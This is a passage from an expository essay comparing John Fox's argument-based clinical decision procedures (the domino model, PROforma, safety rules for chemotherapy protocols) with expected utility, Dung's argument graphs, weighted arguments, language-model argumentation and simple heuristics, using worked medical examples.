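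The experts must also be able to say what they do. In *Book reviews* (Schwartz and Gilhooly, 1991), the psychologist S. Schwartz discusses Fox's 1990 paper alongside work by Donald Broadbent, who showed that people can become skilled at a task without being able to explain how they do it. They can also learn to answer questions about a task correctly and still perform it badly. A program built from such people's stated reasons might give clear explanations that had little to do with their success. Gary Klein's studies of fire fighters raise a further doubt. *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making* (Fox, Cooper and Glasspool, 2013) reports Klein's finding that experts neither estimated probabilities and utilities nor generated several options and compared them on the same criteria. The second method is close to what Fox's program does.

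Fox and Krause are nearly as critical of early expert systems, which took their rules from experts, as they are of expected utility. They complain that the systems were brittle and lacked a decision theory, and that the builders had not worked out how to represent costs, benefits and preferences, whether in numbers or in words. Printing out the rules also explained little. A doctor who reads that weight loss in an elderly patient suggests cancer may also want to know why, and a program that stores only the rule cannot give the reason. Fox and Parsons include the early programs from Fox's own laboratory in the criticism, and present the later theory as an attempt to correct these faults.

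### From a dilemma to a decision

The procedure starts with an observation, such as a new symptom. The program sets a goal of explaining it and searches its stored knowledge for causes. If it finds only one satisfactory explanation, there is nothing to decide, and it moves on to what should be done. If it finds several, it has what Fox and Krause call a dilemma and sets a further goal of resolving it. Likewise, it needs to decide between treatments only if more than one is acceptable.

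The program then identifies the type of decision, such as diagnosis or treatment. Each type has stored guidance on where to find options and which information is relevant. The program builds arguments from the information as it arrives, and some of these arguments may add options to the original list. If the program cannot decide which test to order, it treats that choice as a smaller decision and applies the same procedure.

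In their 1991 paper, Fox and Krause write each argument as a triple:

(claim, sign, grounds)

The claim is a statement such as "the patient has cancer". The sign, or label, shows how the argument bears on the claim. The grounds are the facts the argument starts from and the theories that connect those facts to the claim. In the simple rule from Fox's early program, the claim is cancer, the sign is "supported", and the grounds are the patient's age, the weight loss and the rule itself. In ordinary logic, one proof of a claim is enough. Here an argument may be mistaken, so the program keeps every argument it finds, including those that contradict one another.

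In the simplest version there are four labels. "Confirmed" means that the argument establishes the claim, and "eliminated" means that it rules the claim out. "Supported" and "opposed" mean that it makes the claim more or less credible, without indicating how much. The program combines the labels by four rules:

- An option is conceivable if no argument eliminates it.
- It is possible if it is conceivable and at least one argument supports it.
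- It is plausible if it is possible and no argument opposes it.
- It is confirmed if it is conceivable and at least one argument confirms it.

Suppose that an abnormal heart tracing supports a diagnosis of infarct and the patient's youth opposes it. Infarct is then possible but not plausible. If a blood test confirms infarct, the patient's youth no longer matters. Elimination always overrides confirmation, so if one argument confirms an option and another eliminates it, the option is not even conceivable.

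A doctor can learn these rules in a minute and check them by hand, but they discard a lot of information. They class an option as possible whether it has ten arguments for it and one against, or one for it and ten against. An option with a single weak argument in its favour is plausible as long as nobody has thought of an objection. Fox and Krause acknowledge that the classes are coarse, but report that they were adequate for the Oxford System of Medicine, their program for general practitioners, and that finer numerical distinctions often give only "illusory precision" when data are limited. *Recollections of John Fox* (Wyatt, 2022) describes that program, a five-year project with Oxford University Press, as a starting point for Fox's ideas on symbolic decision procedures.

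The alternative is to count the arguments for and against each option. In 1991 Fox and Krause suggested choosing the option with the highest ratio of arguments for to arguments against, and in 1992 they used the proportion of arguments about an option that support it. In their 2013 paper, Fox and colleagues gave as an example the number of arguments for minus the number against, which they called the Bentham rule. The three rules do not always favour the same option.

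### Fred Smith's stomach pain

Fox and Krause illustrate the procedure with an imaginary patient, Fred Smith, who is young, has stomach pain after meals and has lost weight. The program finds two possible causes, stomach cancer and a stomach ulcer, which present a dilemma. Its knowledge of diagnosis indicates that Fred's age, his appetite and an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach with a camera, would help tell them apart.

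Fred's youth is an argument against both diseases. It is also an argument for a duodenal ulcer, which occurs just beyond the stomach and is more common in young patients. The program therefore adds duodenal ulcer as a third option, which an influence diagram with only the two original diseases would have missed. Fred's appetite turns out to be normal, which is an argument against cancer. The program orders the endoscopy and suspends the decision. A few days later the result is completely negative, and the program concludes that Fred has no organic disease and prescribes antacids.

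Fox and Krause do not print a tally, but their story contains enough to make one. If pain and weight loss count as separate arguments, the position just before the endoscopy is as follows:

| | Arguments for | Arguments against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric cancer | pain, weight loss | youth, normal appetite | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Gastric ulcer | pain, weight loss | youth | 2/3 = 0.67 |
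| Duodenal ulcer | youth | none | 1/1 = 1.0 |

The duodenal ulcer has the highest share although it has the least evidence, a single argument that isn't about Fred's symptoms. The four symbolic rules also rank the duodenal ulcer first, since it is plausible and the other two diseases are only possible. The ratio rule would require dividing one by zero. The Bentham rule ties the two ulcers at 1 and gives gastric cancer 0.

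This partly reflects how the story is told. Fox and Krause mention elsewhere in the paper that gastric and duodenal ulcers have similar symptoms. If the program had counted pain and weight loss in favour of a duodenal ulcer, that option would have had three arguments for and none against, and would have won under every rule, for a better reason. But the program did not build those arguments, and a user could not tell from the tally that they were missing. The program has less time to find arguments against an option that it adds late, so the share rule can favour the option that the program has examined least.

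The fault is general. An option with one argument for it and none against has a share of 1.0, so it beats an option with nine for and one against, which has a share of 0.9. A designer could reduce the problem by adding one imaginary argument to each side of every option, a standard kind of statistical correction. The shares would then be 2/3 and 10/12, and the option with nine arguments for it would win. Fred's duodenal ulcer would still come first, with a share of 0.67 compared with 0.6 for the gastric ulcer.

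Counting also goes wrong when arguments overlap. Someone whose stomach hurts after meals may eat less and so lose weight, in which case the weight loss adds little evidence beyond the pain. If we count the two as one argument, the share for a gastric ulcer falls from 0.67 to 0.5, although nothing about Fred has changed. The definition of an argument makes it easy to count the same evidence twice by accident. In the 1991 paper, two arguments for the same claim are distinct if their grounds differ, and the grounds include the theory as well as the facts. Fox and Krause also want the program to argue from several kinds of theory, such as causal, anatomical and statistical ones. Fred's weight loss could then support cancer twice, once through a causal theory and once through a statistical one.

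Fox and Parsons justify counting arguments by the idea that more independent grounds should produce more confidence. They acknowledge that counting also treats all supporting arguments as equally strong, which they consider reasonable when nobody knows which are stronger. Because the grounds are stored, a program could in principle check whether two arguments rest on the same fact. But the methods of combination in their paper ignore the grounds, on the view that interactions between arguments do not matter at such a coarse level. This is true of a method that reports only whether the evidence is favourable, because overlap between two favourable arguments does not change the result, but a method that counts arguments can count the same fact twice.

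Bayes' rule shows when counting arguments is safe. In its odds form, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by some factor. The positive blood test for infarct, for example, multiplied them by eight, from 15:85 to 120:85. Suppose that all the diseases start with the same odds, and that every supporting argument multiplies the odds by three and every opposing argument divides them by three. Suppose also that the arguments are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it. The Bentham rule then ranks the options in the same order as Bayes' rule. The share rule does not, because it ranks an option with one argument for and none against above an option with nine for and one against, even though the arguments multiply the odds of the first by only 3 and those of the second by 6,561.

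In medicine, the most dangerous assumption is that all diagnoses start with equal odds. Pain and weight loss might triple the odds of both a rare cancer and a common ulcer, but the ulcer would still be far more likely. A program that counts arguments can account for this only by adding "this disease is rare" as another argument, with the same weight as a normal appetite. This may help explain why Chard found that qualitative and numerical methods disagreed about uncommon diagnoses.

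Fox and Krause deal with the problem of equal weights by letting the program construct arguments about its own arguments. A reason to doubt an assumption behind the argument for cancer weakens that argument, and a reason to doubt the theory behind it weakens it further. Fox and colleagues give a simple case with one reason to prefer A, one reason to prefer B, and a reason to doubt the reason for A. Other things being equal, B should be preferred. Doctors do reason like this, but the method does not settle how many doubtful arguments are worth one good one, and a designer who ranks the strengths finely enough to answer that will be close to using numbers again.

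### When to stop looking

Fox and Krause wanted a program to decide only when the arguments were "persuasively" in favour of an option, not as soon as a score passed a threshold. A chance run of favourable findings could push one option over the threshold, and the next few results might reverse the ranking. Fred's case was easy because they treated the endoscopy as conclusive.

Where no test is decisive, Fox and Krause suggest three conditions a program might use to decide when to stop. It could wait until no further information would change the order of the options, or accept a diagnosis only if it explains all the symptoms. It could also stop if the remaining uncertainty makes no difference to the decision. For example, a doctor who cannot tell a gastric ulcer from a duodenal one can treat both with the same type of drug, an H2-antagonist.

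Fred's diagnosis may not meet the second condition. A clear endoscopy counts heavily against the three diseases on the list, but the conclusion that he has no organic disease follows only if the list was complete. Other illnesses, such as an overactive thyroid, can cause weight loss and would not be visible in the stomach. Antacids might relieve the pain, but that would not explain his weight loss.

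Expected utility theory already includes the third condition, because it assigns no value to information that cannot change the decision. The theory would also justify ordering Fred's endoscopy only if the test were worth its harm and cost. Fred's program orders the endoscopy because its stored knowledge lists the test as relevant to the diagnosis.

Fox and Krause admitted that general criteria for being persuaded were "poorly understood" and might not exist, so each type of decision might need its own criteria. This gap is serious because they had criticised expert systems for lacking a general theory, yet their own procedure lacked one for the step at which the program commits to a decision.

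Fox and colleagues tried to fill the gap in 2013 with a rule that a decision maker should commit if no further information would change the preferred option, or if getting the information would cost more than making the wrong decision. Read literally, the second condition ignores how likely the information is to matter. Suppose a test lowers utility by 2 points, a wrong decision lowers it by 50, and there is a 1% chance that the test would reveal and correct that mistake. The expected gain from the test is 0.5 points, so a program that maximises expected utility would skip it. Under the 2013 rule, the program could not yet commit, because 2 is less than 50.

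### Expected utility as a special case

In his 1990 paper, Fox claimed that the expected utility rule is a special case of his symbolic procedure, so a designer could adopt the general procedure and still use numbers where they were available. We can test this on the chest-pain case. The general procedure has separate steps for building arguments, labelling them, combining the labels and deciding. Suppose each possible outcome of coronary care is an argument, labelled with its probability times its utility. The label is 0.15 × 80 = 12 for an infarct and 0.85 × 95 = 80.75 for no infarct. If the program combines labels by adding them, coronary care scores 92.75, and if it then chooses the option with the highest total, it follows the expected utility rule exactly.

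The claim is therefore correct, but it establishes very little. The procedure can reproduce expected utility because designers may choose any labels and method of combining them. Expected utility is, in the same sense, a special case of what a spreadsheet can calculate. The axioms in the previous section justify one particular way of combining probabilities and utilities, so they do not justify a program that uses the same framework to count arguments.

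Fox and Parsons show that arguments can follow the laws of probability without using numbers. In one of their systems, a plus sign means that the probability of a claim rises, a minus sign that it falls, a double plus that it rises to 1, and a double minus that it falls to 0. Two plus signs combine to give a plus, but a plus and a minus give a question mark, because the result depends on which change is larger. With this interpretation of the signs, the reasoning is sound (every conclusion it reaches is correct) and complete (it reaches every correct conclusion that the signs allow).

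In Fred's case, gastric cancer and gastric ulcer both have arguments on each side, so both get a question mark. Duodenal ulcer gets a plus, which means only that it is more likely than before. A rise from 1% to 2% would get the same sign as a rise from 10% to 60%. The method makes no mistakes, but it often gives no answer when the arguments conflict, and Fox designed the procedure to resolve such conflicts. Counting the arguments always gives an answer, but it requires the doubtful assumptions that they are equally strong and independent. Expected utility requires somebody to supply the probabilities and utilities.

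Fred's case is also mainly about what to believe, while expected utility is a rule for choosing what to do. Fox and Parsons found that arguments about beliefs differ in kind from arguments about actions. The claim that symptoms support a diagnosis of cancer is about evidence, but the claim that cancer supports chemotherapy adds a judgment that cancer is bad and that someone should do something about it. They therefore use one logic for beliefs, a second for values and a third to combine them.

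Their example is a patient with benign polyps in the colon. The polyps may become cancerous, the cancer may kill the patient, and death is intolerable. Surgery prevents the cancer, which is an argument for operating, but it has side effects, which are an argument against. The program commits to surgery because the side effects are preferable to death and no argument rules surgery out. A surgeon or a patient could follow every step and dispute any of them.

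But "may" doesn't distinguish a 1% chance that the polyps will become cancerous from a 60% chance. The signs would be the same, and the program would recommend surgery in both cases. A 90-year-old patient with a very small risk might reasonably refuse. To include that reason, somebody would have to write a separate argument about age or low risk, and another to establish that it outweighs the fear of cancer. With expected utility, changing one probability could reverse the recommendation.

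Values are also hard to combine without numbers. In a shorter paper, *On using arguments for reasoning about actions and values*, Fox and Parsons give a combination of two independent conditions the value of the better one. Taken literally, this rule would count an illness with free treatment as good. In the longer paper, they mark a combination of good and bad as undetermined. They also leave the formal rules for reasoning from an action to its effects for future work, so their logic covers the expected value of situations but not yet of choices.

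The last example is Parsons's own decision about whether to concentrate on research or teaching. Teaching is certain to lead to a senior university job, and research might lead to a job in industry. Both jobs are completely desirable. The program ranks teaching higher because a certain route to the best outcome is better than an uncertain one. Expected utility theory would give the same answer. If both routes had been uncertain, the program would have given them the same sign and could not have ranked one above the other, even if one had a 90% chance of success and the other 10%.

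## Argument-based systems from clinical guidelines to language models

Fox and his colleagues tried out their procedure in the Oxford System of Medicine. *The design of the Oxford System of Medicine* (Gordon, O'Neil and colleagues, 1990) describes it as a prototype for doctors in primary care. It ran on a PC and gave interactive help during a consultation. According to Wyatt, the designers stored many thousands of medical facts and a handful of general rules that applied to all of them. A fact might be that stomach ulcers cause pain after meals, and a rule might be that if a disease causes a symptom and the patient has that symptom, this is an argument for the disease. In principle, the designers could add a disease by adding only facts, whereas adding one to Heckerman's Pathfinder would have required a new set of probabilities.

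The procedure ended once the program had chosen an option. Fox's laboratory turned next to cancer treatment, which can go on for months, and test results during that time may change what is best for the patient. The researchers therefore extended the procedure to include plans and their execution, and called the result the domino model.

### The domino model

The domino has six parts: beliefs about the situation, goals, options, commitments, plans and actions. Each arrow between them represents a kind of reasoning. As in the original procedure, a belief that something is wrong leads through goals, options and arguments to a commitment. A commitment to a diagnosis becomes a new belief, which may lead to a new goal, such as finding a treatment. A commitment to a treatment becomes a plan, which leads to actions. The results of those actions change the beliefs, and the cycle begins again.

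Fox and colleagues illustrate the model with a simulation in which separate programs cooperate to treat an imaginary patient, Mrs Smith. They say that the case is not meant to be medically realistic. A program with knowledge of heart disease goes through the domino first:

| Part of the domino | Content in Mrs Smith's case |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | She is elderly and has chest pain, so she may have an infarct |
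| Goals | Manage the infarct, which includes preventing blood clots and relieving pain |
| Options | Aspirin or clopidogrel |
| Commitment | Aspirin, provisionally |
| Plan | Ask a second program, which knows about drug safety, to confirm the choice |
| Action | Send the request |

Aspirin and clopidogrel both prevent clots, relieve pain and are easy to obtain, but aspirin is also cheap, so the heart program ranks it first. It makes the choice provisional because an infarct is dangerous. The safety program then evaluates the same decision using its own knowledge base. One of its general rules generates an argument against any treatment that worsens a condition the patient has. The knowledge base includes the fact that aspirin aggravates gastritis (an inflamed stomach lining), and the program finds gastritis in Mrs Smith's records, so it recommends clopidogrel. The heart program requests the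 reasons, adds the gastritis argument to its own list, and now ranks clopidogrel first.

The simulation adds up the arguments for and against. On the arguments that Fox and colleagues describe, however, the result should be a tie, because aspirin started one argument ahead on price and the gastritis cancels that lead. Their account omits some details, which may explain why the simulation's result differs. Either way, counting arguments gives a risk to the patient's stomach no more weight than a low price.

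Another fault is that one of the program's arguments for clopidogrel is false, because the drug prevents clots but is not a painkiller. The program also treats the two drugs as alternatives, although doctors often prescribe them together after an infarct. Because the arguments are stored in words, a cardiologist reading them could quickly find and correct the false one. The missing option of prescribing both drugs is harder to notice, because no argument mentions it.

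The domino works best when circumstances change. If Mrs Smith began to bleed, the program would update its beliefs and reconsider the drug. An influence diagram can also include later decisions, but somebody has to add the possible bleeding to it beforehand. The diagram can then take that possibility into account when choosing the first drug. The domino as Fox and colleagues describe it reacts to bleeding only after it starts, unless one of the original arguments was about bleeding.

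### PROforma

Fox's group turned the domino into a computer language, PROforma, for writing clinical guidelines that a computer can execute. As Fox explains in *The CREDO stack*, the arrows that lead to a commitment became a single type of task, the decision, and those that lead from a commitment to actions became another, the plan. The language has four types of task in all:

- An enquiry asks for information from a person, a database or a device.
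- A decision contains a set of options, rules for constructing arguments for and against each, and rules for recommending one or more of them.
- An action asks somebody to do something, such as prescribe a drug.
- A plan groups other tasks, including smaller plans, and sets the conditions for finishing or abandoning them.

In *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006) used PROforma to build a system that let pharmacists monitor patients with high blood pressure. The program begins with an enquiry about the patient, then decides whether the patient needs an urgent referral, whether the treatment should change and when the next check is due. Depending on these decisions, it directs the pharmacist to refer the patient urgently or to see them again in two, four or eight weeks. If the patient's drugs need changing, it starts a smaller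 plan that produces advice for a general practitioner.

An arrow from one task to another means that the second cannot start until the first has finished. Even then, the second may not start, because each task also has its own preconditions. For example, the program starts "urgent referral" only if the decision about referral has finished and its result was yes.

Sutton and colleagues had the general practitioner select the second drug if a patient needed more than one. The program could have done this too, but they thought doctors and pharmacists would trust it more if it left such details to the doctor. The language does not require this restraint. A designer can give each option a rule for when the program should recommend it, or configure the program to commit to the option automatically, so the same stored guideline can advise a doctor or act without one.

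PROforma implements only part of the theory behind it. In Fred Smith's case, an argument about his age added a duodenal ulcer to the list of possible diagnoses, but Fox and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that the software for running PROforma could only retrieve options from its stored knowledge. The designer would have had to list duodenal ulcer in advance, as the designer of an influence diagram would. The language also had no support for learning from experience and no special features for monitoring a patient, although a programmer could build monitoring from its other features.

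Accounts differ on how easily doctors can read PROforma. Fox describes its task models as "clinician friendly" and says that clinicians can design and test guidelines themselves. Sutton and colleagues found the language adequate for the reasoning their system needed, but not convenient for working out the guideline with the team's clinicians. For that they drew flow diagrams in UML, a standard notation for designing software, and then translated them into PROforma. PROforma's own diagrams show each decision as a circle, without its options and arguments.

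Sutton had written the published standard for PROforma with Fox, so he was unlikely to be biased against it. His finding matters because Fox's case for arguments depends on doctors being able to read and dispute them. When the program is running, they can do so more easily than the diagrams suggest. In a breast cancer system that Fox describes, the doctor sees a list of recommended treatments and can open each one to read the arguments for and against it, with links to the evidence. It is harder for a doctor to check the guideline before anyone uses it.

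### Obligations and permissions

A program that weighs arguments can recommend something dangerous if enough arguments favour it. Fox and Subrata Das discuss safety at length in their book *Safe and Sound* (2000). Fox summarises the book in *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), where he says they were attracted to logic because their programs were for treating real cancer patients. They wanted design tools with a strong enough formal basis to give "some guarantees of quality and integrity".

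Das had already helped to develop safety rules of this kind for OaSiS, a system that supports doctors who treat cancer patients in clinical trials. A clinic might use as many as 40 trial protocols of 30 to 50 pages each. With chemotherapy there is often little room between a dose that works and one that threatens the patient's life. Hammond, Harris and colleagues (1994), in *Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support*, analysed many protocols and extracted general rules from them. They set out four in detail, which can be paraphrased as follows:

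- If a necessary treatment has a hazardous effect, take any compatible step that helps to avoid it. Patients who receive methotrexate, for example, also receive folinic acid to limit the damage to their bone marrow.
- If doing a necessary step wrongly would be hazardous, warn the user. Piroxantrone needs a slow infusion because of the risk of major seizures.
- Do not add a treatment that makes a hazardous effect of a necessary one worse, if there is an alternative that does not. Cisplatin can damage the kidneys, so doctors should avoid antibiotics such as gentamicin, which can also damage them, during cisplatin treatment and immediately afterwards.
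- Do not add a treatment that makes a necessary one less effective, if it is unnecessary or has an alternative. Aspirin weakens one form of interferon, while another painkiller, indomethacin, does not.

Hammond and colleagues first wrote the rules as constraints that the program checked whenever the doctor changed its proposed treatment. The constraints could not express the order of events, which can be critical because giving the drug taxol after cisplatin, instead of before it, can cause a severe loss of white blood cells. They also could not express what a doctor must do and may do. The researchers therefore experimented with a logic that has symbols for "obligatory", "authorised", "safe", "recommended" and "preferred", and for the interval in which something happens.

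Suppose a patient on cisplatin develops an infection, and the doctor adds gentamicin to the plan. The program finds that cisplatin is necessary but can damage the kidneys, and that gentamicin makes this more likely while another antibiotic would not. Gentamicin is therefore not authorised, and the program should propose the other drug. If the plan includes methotrexate, folinic acid is obligatory. A plan passes if it contains every obligatory action and no action that lacks a required authorisation.

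These rules can protect patients from errors in a designer's utility estimates. If a designer using expected utility rates kidney damage 20 points too mild, the program may recommend gentamicin. The rule prohibits gentamicin, whatever its benefits, as long as a harmless alternative exists. But it does not help with the hardest case, when gentamicin is the only antibiotic that will work and the doctor has to weigh the infection against the patient's kidneys. Somebody also has to decide which effects count as "potentially hazardous", and the rules do not specify how probable a side effect must be to count.

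Because the rules are general, they can catch dangerous combinations that nobody has thought about, provided somebody has recorded the relevant facts. If a program's knowledge base includes the effects of two drugs on the kidneys, it can flag the combination even if no protocol mentions it, but it will miss the combination if either effect is not recorded. The European Union's research database, CORDIS, describes a later project that set out to combine the domino with "safety axioms" based on this work, to deal with unforeseeable hazards.

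Hammond and colleagues also found instructions that they did not know how to represent. One protocol told doctors not to treat a high level of bilirubin, a substance that the liver normally clears from the blood, as a reason to reduce the dose of etoposide. Doctors might still have other good reasons to reduce it. To represent this instruction, a program needs a way for one argument to defeat another.

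### Dung's argument graphs

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a simple theory of how arguments defeat one another in 1995. He ignored what the arguments are about and considered only which arguments attack which. The result is a graph, with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Consider three arguments about a patient in pain:

- A: The drug relieves pain, so the patient should have it.
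- B: The patient has an ulcer, which rules the drug out.
- C: An endoscopy shows no ulcer.

C attacks B, because it denies the fact on which B depends, and B attacks A. To decide which arguments to accept, we start with those that have no attackers. Only C has none, so we accept C and reject B. B was A's only attacker, so we also accept A, and the patient can have the drug. Without the endoscopy, B would have no attackers, and we would accept B and reject A.

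In Dung's terms, C defends A by attacking B, which attacks A. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The set containing A and C is therefore admissible, but the set containing only A is not, because A does not attack B. The step-by-step method we used is the most cautious of several ways to select an acceptable set, and Dung called its result the grounded extension.

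The method can also end without an answer. Suppose a second endoscopy does show an ulcer. This gives a fourth argument, D, and C and D attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the cautious method accepts none of them. One of the two largest admissible sets contains A and C, and in it the patient has the drug. The other contains B and D, and in it the patient does not. The graph shows where the disagreement lies, but somebody still has to decide which endoscopy to believe.

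Dung's theory makes precise an idea that Fox and Krause had left vague, that a program can construct arguments about its own arguments. It also avoids double counting, since C would also defeat a second argument with the same weakness as B. However, a single unanswered attack defeats an argument, however weak the attack is. If a designer included "the drug tastes unpleasant" as an attack on A, and nobody thought of a reply, the patient would not get the drug. The designer therefore has to exclude objections that should count for something but not be decisive.

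The theory also treats C as settled. Suppose the probability of an ulcer was 30% before the endoscopy, and the test misses 5% of ulcers and gives no false positives. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a negative result is 0.015/0.715, or about 2%. If the drug could kill a patient with an ulcer and another painkiller were nearly as good, a 2% risk might be too high. The expected utility rule would take this risk into account, but the graph accepts the drug whether the risk is 2% or 0.002%.

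### Arguments with strengths

One solution is to give every argument an initial strength between 0 and 1. In a common method, the final strength of an argument with a single attacker is its initial strength multiplied by one minus the attacker's final strength. Suppose that C attacks B, B attacks A, and their initial strengths are 0.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.95 for C. C has no attackers and stays at 0.95. B falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and A ends at 0.8 × 0.955, or about 0.76. Without the endoscopy (argument C), B would stay at 0.9 and A would end at 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

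The result now changes gradually. If the endoscopy was of poor quality and C has a strength of only 0.5, A ends at 0.44. To decide whether 0.44 justifies giving the drug, somebody must choose a threshold as well as the initial strengths.

Clinical systems usually combine the numbers more simply. Xiao and Greer (2023), in *Linked Argumentation Graphs for Multidisciplinary Decision Support*, give each argument a direction, for or against, and a weight. Their program combines the weights for each option and recommends the one with the strongest overall support. They designed it for breast cancer, where diagnosis and treatment involve more than 65 decision points and several kinds of specialist. Each specialist has a separate program with its own graph of arguments, and the programs exchange arguments when their recommendations conflict.

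Liu and Xiao (2023), in *Toward a Value-Based Therapy Recommendation Model*, add arguments based on what the patient cares about. They found about 2,500 research papers that connected breast cancer with any of 29 values, then reviewed by hand the 341 that also mentioned a standard treatment. For example, British guidelines allow both chemotherapy and hormone treatment for tumours that respond to oestrogen, but the papers suggested that chemotherapy may be better for a patient who is concerned about how long treatment takes.

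Suppose the clinical arguments give hormone treatment 0.8 and chemotherapy 0.6, and the patient's concern about time adds 0.3 to chemotherapy. Chemotherapy then scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.8. Liu and Xiao's program lets the user adjust the relative importance of clinical evidence and values. If the user halves the weight of values, chemotherapy falls to 0.75 and hormone treatment scores higher. The recommendation therefore depends on a setting that has no obviously correct value. The program also starts with default values based on the patient's occupation, which the patient can correct. A patient who does not check them carefully will get advice suited to a typical member of her profession.

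Weighted graphs bring back the numbers that Fox wanted to avoid, and in some ways these numbers are worse, because their meaning is much less clear. A utility stands for a definite gamble between the best and worst outcomes, as in the chest-pain case. The ulcer argument's strength of 0.9, however, could represent the probability that the patient has an ulcer, the probability that the drug would harm someone with an ulcer, or the severity of the harm. An analyst using expected utility has to estimate these separately, so a patient can dispute how bad the harm would be without disputing how likely it is.

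A defender of weighted arguments could reply that rough numbers are good enough. *Argumentation and decision making*, by Parsons and Fox, describes a program for diagnosing leukaemia that attached a certainty factor to each rule and agreed with an expert 64% of the time. When the researchers limited the factors to two values, roughly "certain" and "uncertain", the number of correct diagnoses rose by 5%. This suggests that the finer numbers contained little information, although the same might not happen in a field with better data.

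*The CREDO stack* (Fox, 2020), a later version of Fox's earlier paper, describes a PROforma system for COVID-19 called Pathfinder (not Heckerman's system of the same name). It combines arguments numerically where statistics are available and weighs pros and cons where they are not. This makes good use of the data, but readers need to know which method produced each recommendation.

### Arguments written by language models

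In all these systems, people must write the arguments, or at least the rules that generate them. A language model can write plausible arguments about almost any question in seconds, and a formal method can then decide between them. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025) ask a language model for arguments for and against a claim, and in some versions for further arguments about those arguments. The model also rates the strength of each argument. A fixed formula of the kind described above then calculates the claim's final strength, and the system accepts the claim if the result is high enough.

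The argument method was tested on true-or-false claims, some made from medical examination questions. The baselines included asking the model directly and asking it to reason step by step. The argument method was about as accurate as step-by-step reasoning. Its main advantage is that the answer follows from the listed arguments by a known calculation. A user who thinks an argument is wrong can lower its strength or add an objection, and predict which way the answer will move.

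The calculation guarantees only that the answer follows from the arguments and their strengths. If a language model invented the endoscopy in our example, Dung's method would still accept C, reject B and recommend the drug. PROforma reduces this danger by storing the grounds of each argument. A designer could similarly discard any argument from a language model whose facts do not appear in the patient's record. That would catch the invented endoscopy, but not a missing argument or a false general claim about the drug.

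The strengths a model assigns to arguments may be no more reliable than the arguments themselves. To assign a strength to "the ulcer rules the drug out", the model has to judge the probability and the harm together. If the harm distorted its estimate of the probability, as happened with the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested, the distortion would be hard to detect.

### What hospitals use

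PROforma has had some practical success. Fox reports that general practitioners in New Zealand used it for common conditions such as childhood asthma, and that the British health service ran a symptom checker built with it. In 2020 the emergency department of a large hospital in Liverpool routinely used a system based on it. The publisher Elsevier bought InferMed, one of the companies Fox co-founded, in 2015.

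Much clinical decision support, however, consists of alerts and reminders that depend on simple rules, and most of it follows neither expected utility nor Fox's procedure. The Arden Syntax, one of the languages for writing such rules, puts each medical decision in a separate module that specifies when the rule is relevant, what conditions must hold and what the program should do. For example, if a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it, the program displays a warning. Such a rule resembles a single argument against the drug. The program does not look for arguments for it or compare it with the alternatives, and it contains no probabilities or utilities.

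Xiao and Greer suggest one reason why argument-based systems have not spread further. They complain that the arguments in systems such as PROforma can be interpreted only by the software that runs them and are hard to link to a hospital's electronic records. They were proposing a replacement, so they had an interest in emphasising the problem. But a simple alert needs only a few items from the record, while a program that weighs arguments about every option needs many more, in a form it can process.

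The other common type of program calculates a risk from past patients' data, such as the probability that someone will develop a dangerous infection, and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. Wyatt notes that Fox's ideas diverged from these data-driven approaches, which have become much more prominent over the past thirty years. A risk score supplies only the probability for an expected utility calculation, and the alert threshold implies the utilities. By the reasoning used for the chest-pain case, alerting staff at 20% implies that a missed infection is four times as bad as a false alarm. If the hospital chose 20% only to keep the number of alerts manageable, it may never have considered whether that ratio is right.

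## Simple rules and safety thresholds

Simple rules like those behind hospital alerts are convenient, and some psychologists argue that a rule that ignores most of the facts can also be as accurate as a calculation that uses them all. Other critics of expected utility keep its probabilities and utilities but do not let a high expected utility make up for a serious risk of disaster.

### Satisficing, recognition and equal weights

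The result of satisficing, Simon's method of taking the first option that is good enough, depends on where the search starts. Suppose a program accepts any option that scores at least 85 and considers the ordinary ward first for our patient with a 15% chance of an infarct. The ward scores 89.5, so the program recommends it without evaluating coronary care, which scores 92.75. If it had started with coronary care, it would have recommended that instead. A designer who uses satisficing in a hazardous domain should therefore put the safest option first.

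The fire fighters whom Gary Klein studied also stopped at the first workable action. In Klein's account, an experienced commander recognises a familiar kind of fire, which brings a likely response to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and looks for another only if they foresee a problem. This is satisficing, with experience determining which option is considered first. The method offers little protection when an unusual fire looks like a familiar one, and it is hard to program because commanders may not be able to list the signs they recognise.

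A few cues can sometimes predict what experts will do. *Training fast and frugal heuristics in military decision making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) presents a three-cue rule that predicted about 80% of infantry decisions by British Army experts, though this does not show that the experts were right. *Naturalistic Heuristics for Decision Making* (Keller, Cokely and colleagues, 2010) looks for common ground between research like Klein's and explicit rules, using emergency diagnosis as a case study.

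The psychologist Robyn Dawes simplified the calculation by giving every fact the same weight. In an equal-weight model, a person chooses the relevant facts and decides whether each counts for or against an option, and the program adds them up. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, cite evidence from personnel selection that such sums sometimes forecast better than linear regression, which estimates a separate weight for each fact from past cases. They also cite a study of seven real investment portfolios in which none of 13 versions of a standard optimisation method did better than equal weights.

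An equal-weight model resembles Fox's method of counting arguments, but it uses the same list of facts for every option. An option therefore cannot come first merely because the program has examined it least, which is how duodenal ulcer came first in Fred Smith's case.

### A tree for coronary care

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have promoted such rules since the 1990s. *Simple heuristics* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a tree that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three questions. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5 years, regardless of how much older.

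The best-known tree concerns the same choice as our chest-pain case. Hagen's *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (1997) reports that more than half of the patients admitted to American hospitals with chest pain turn out not to have acute cardiac ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The paper introduces Green and Mehr's *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997), a study from a 100-bed rural hospital in Michigan.

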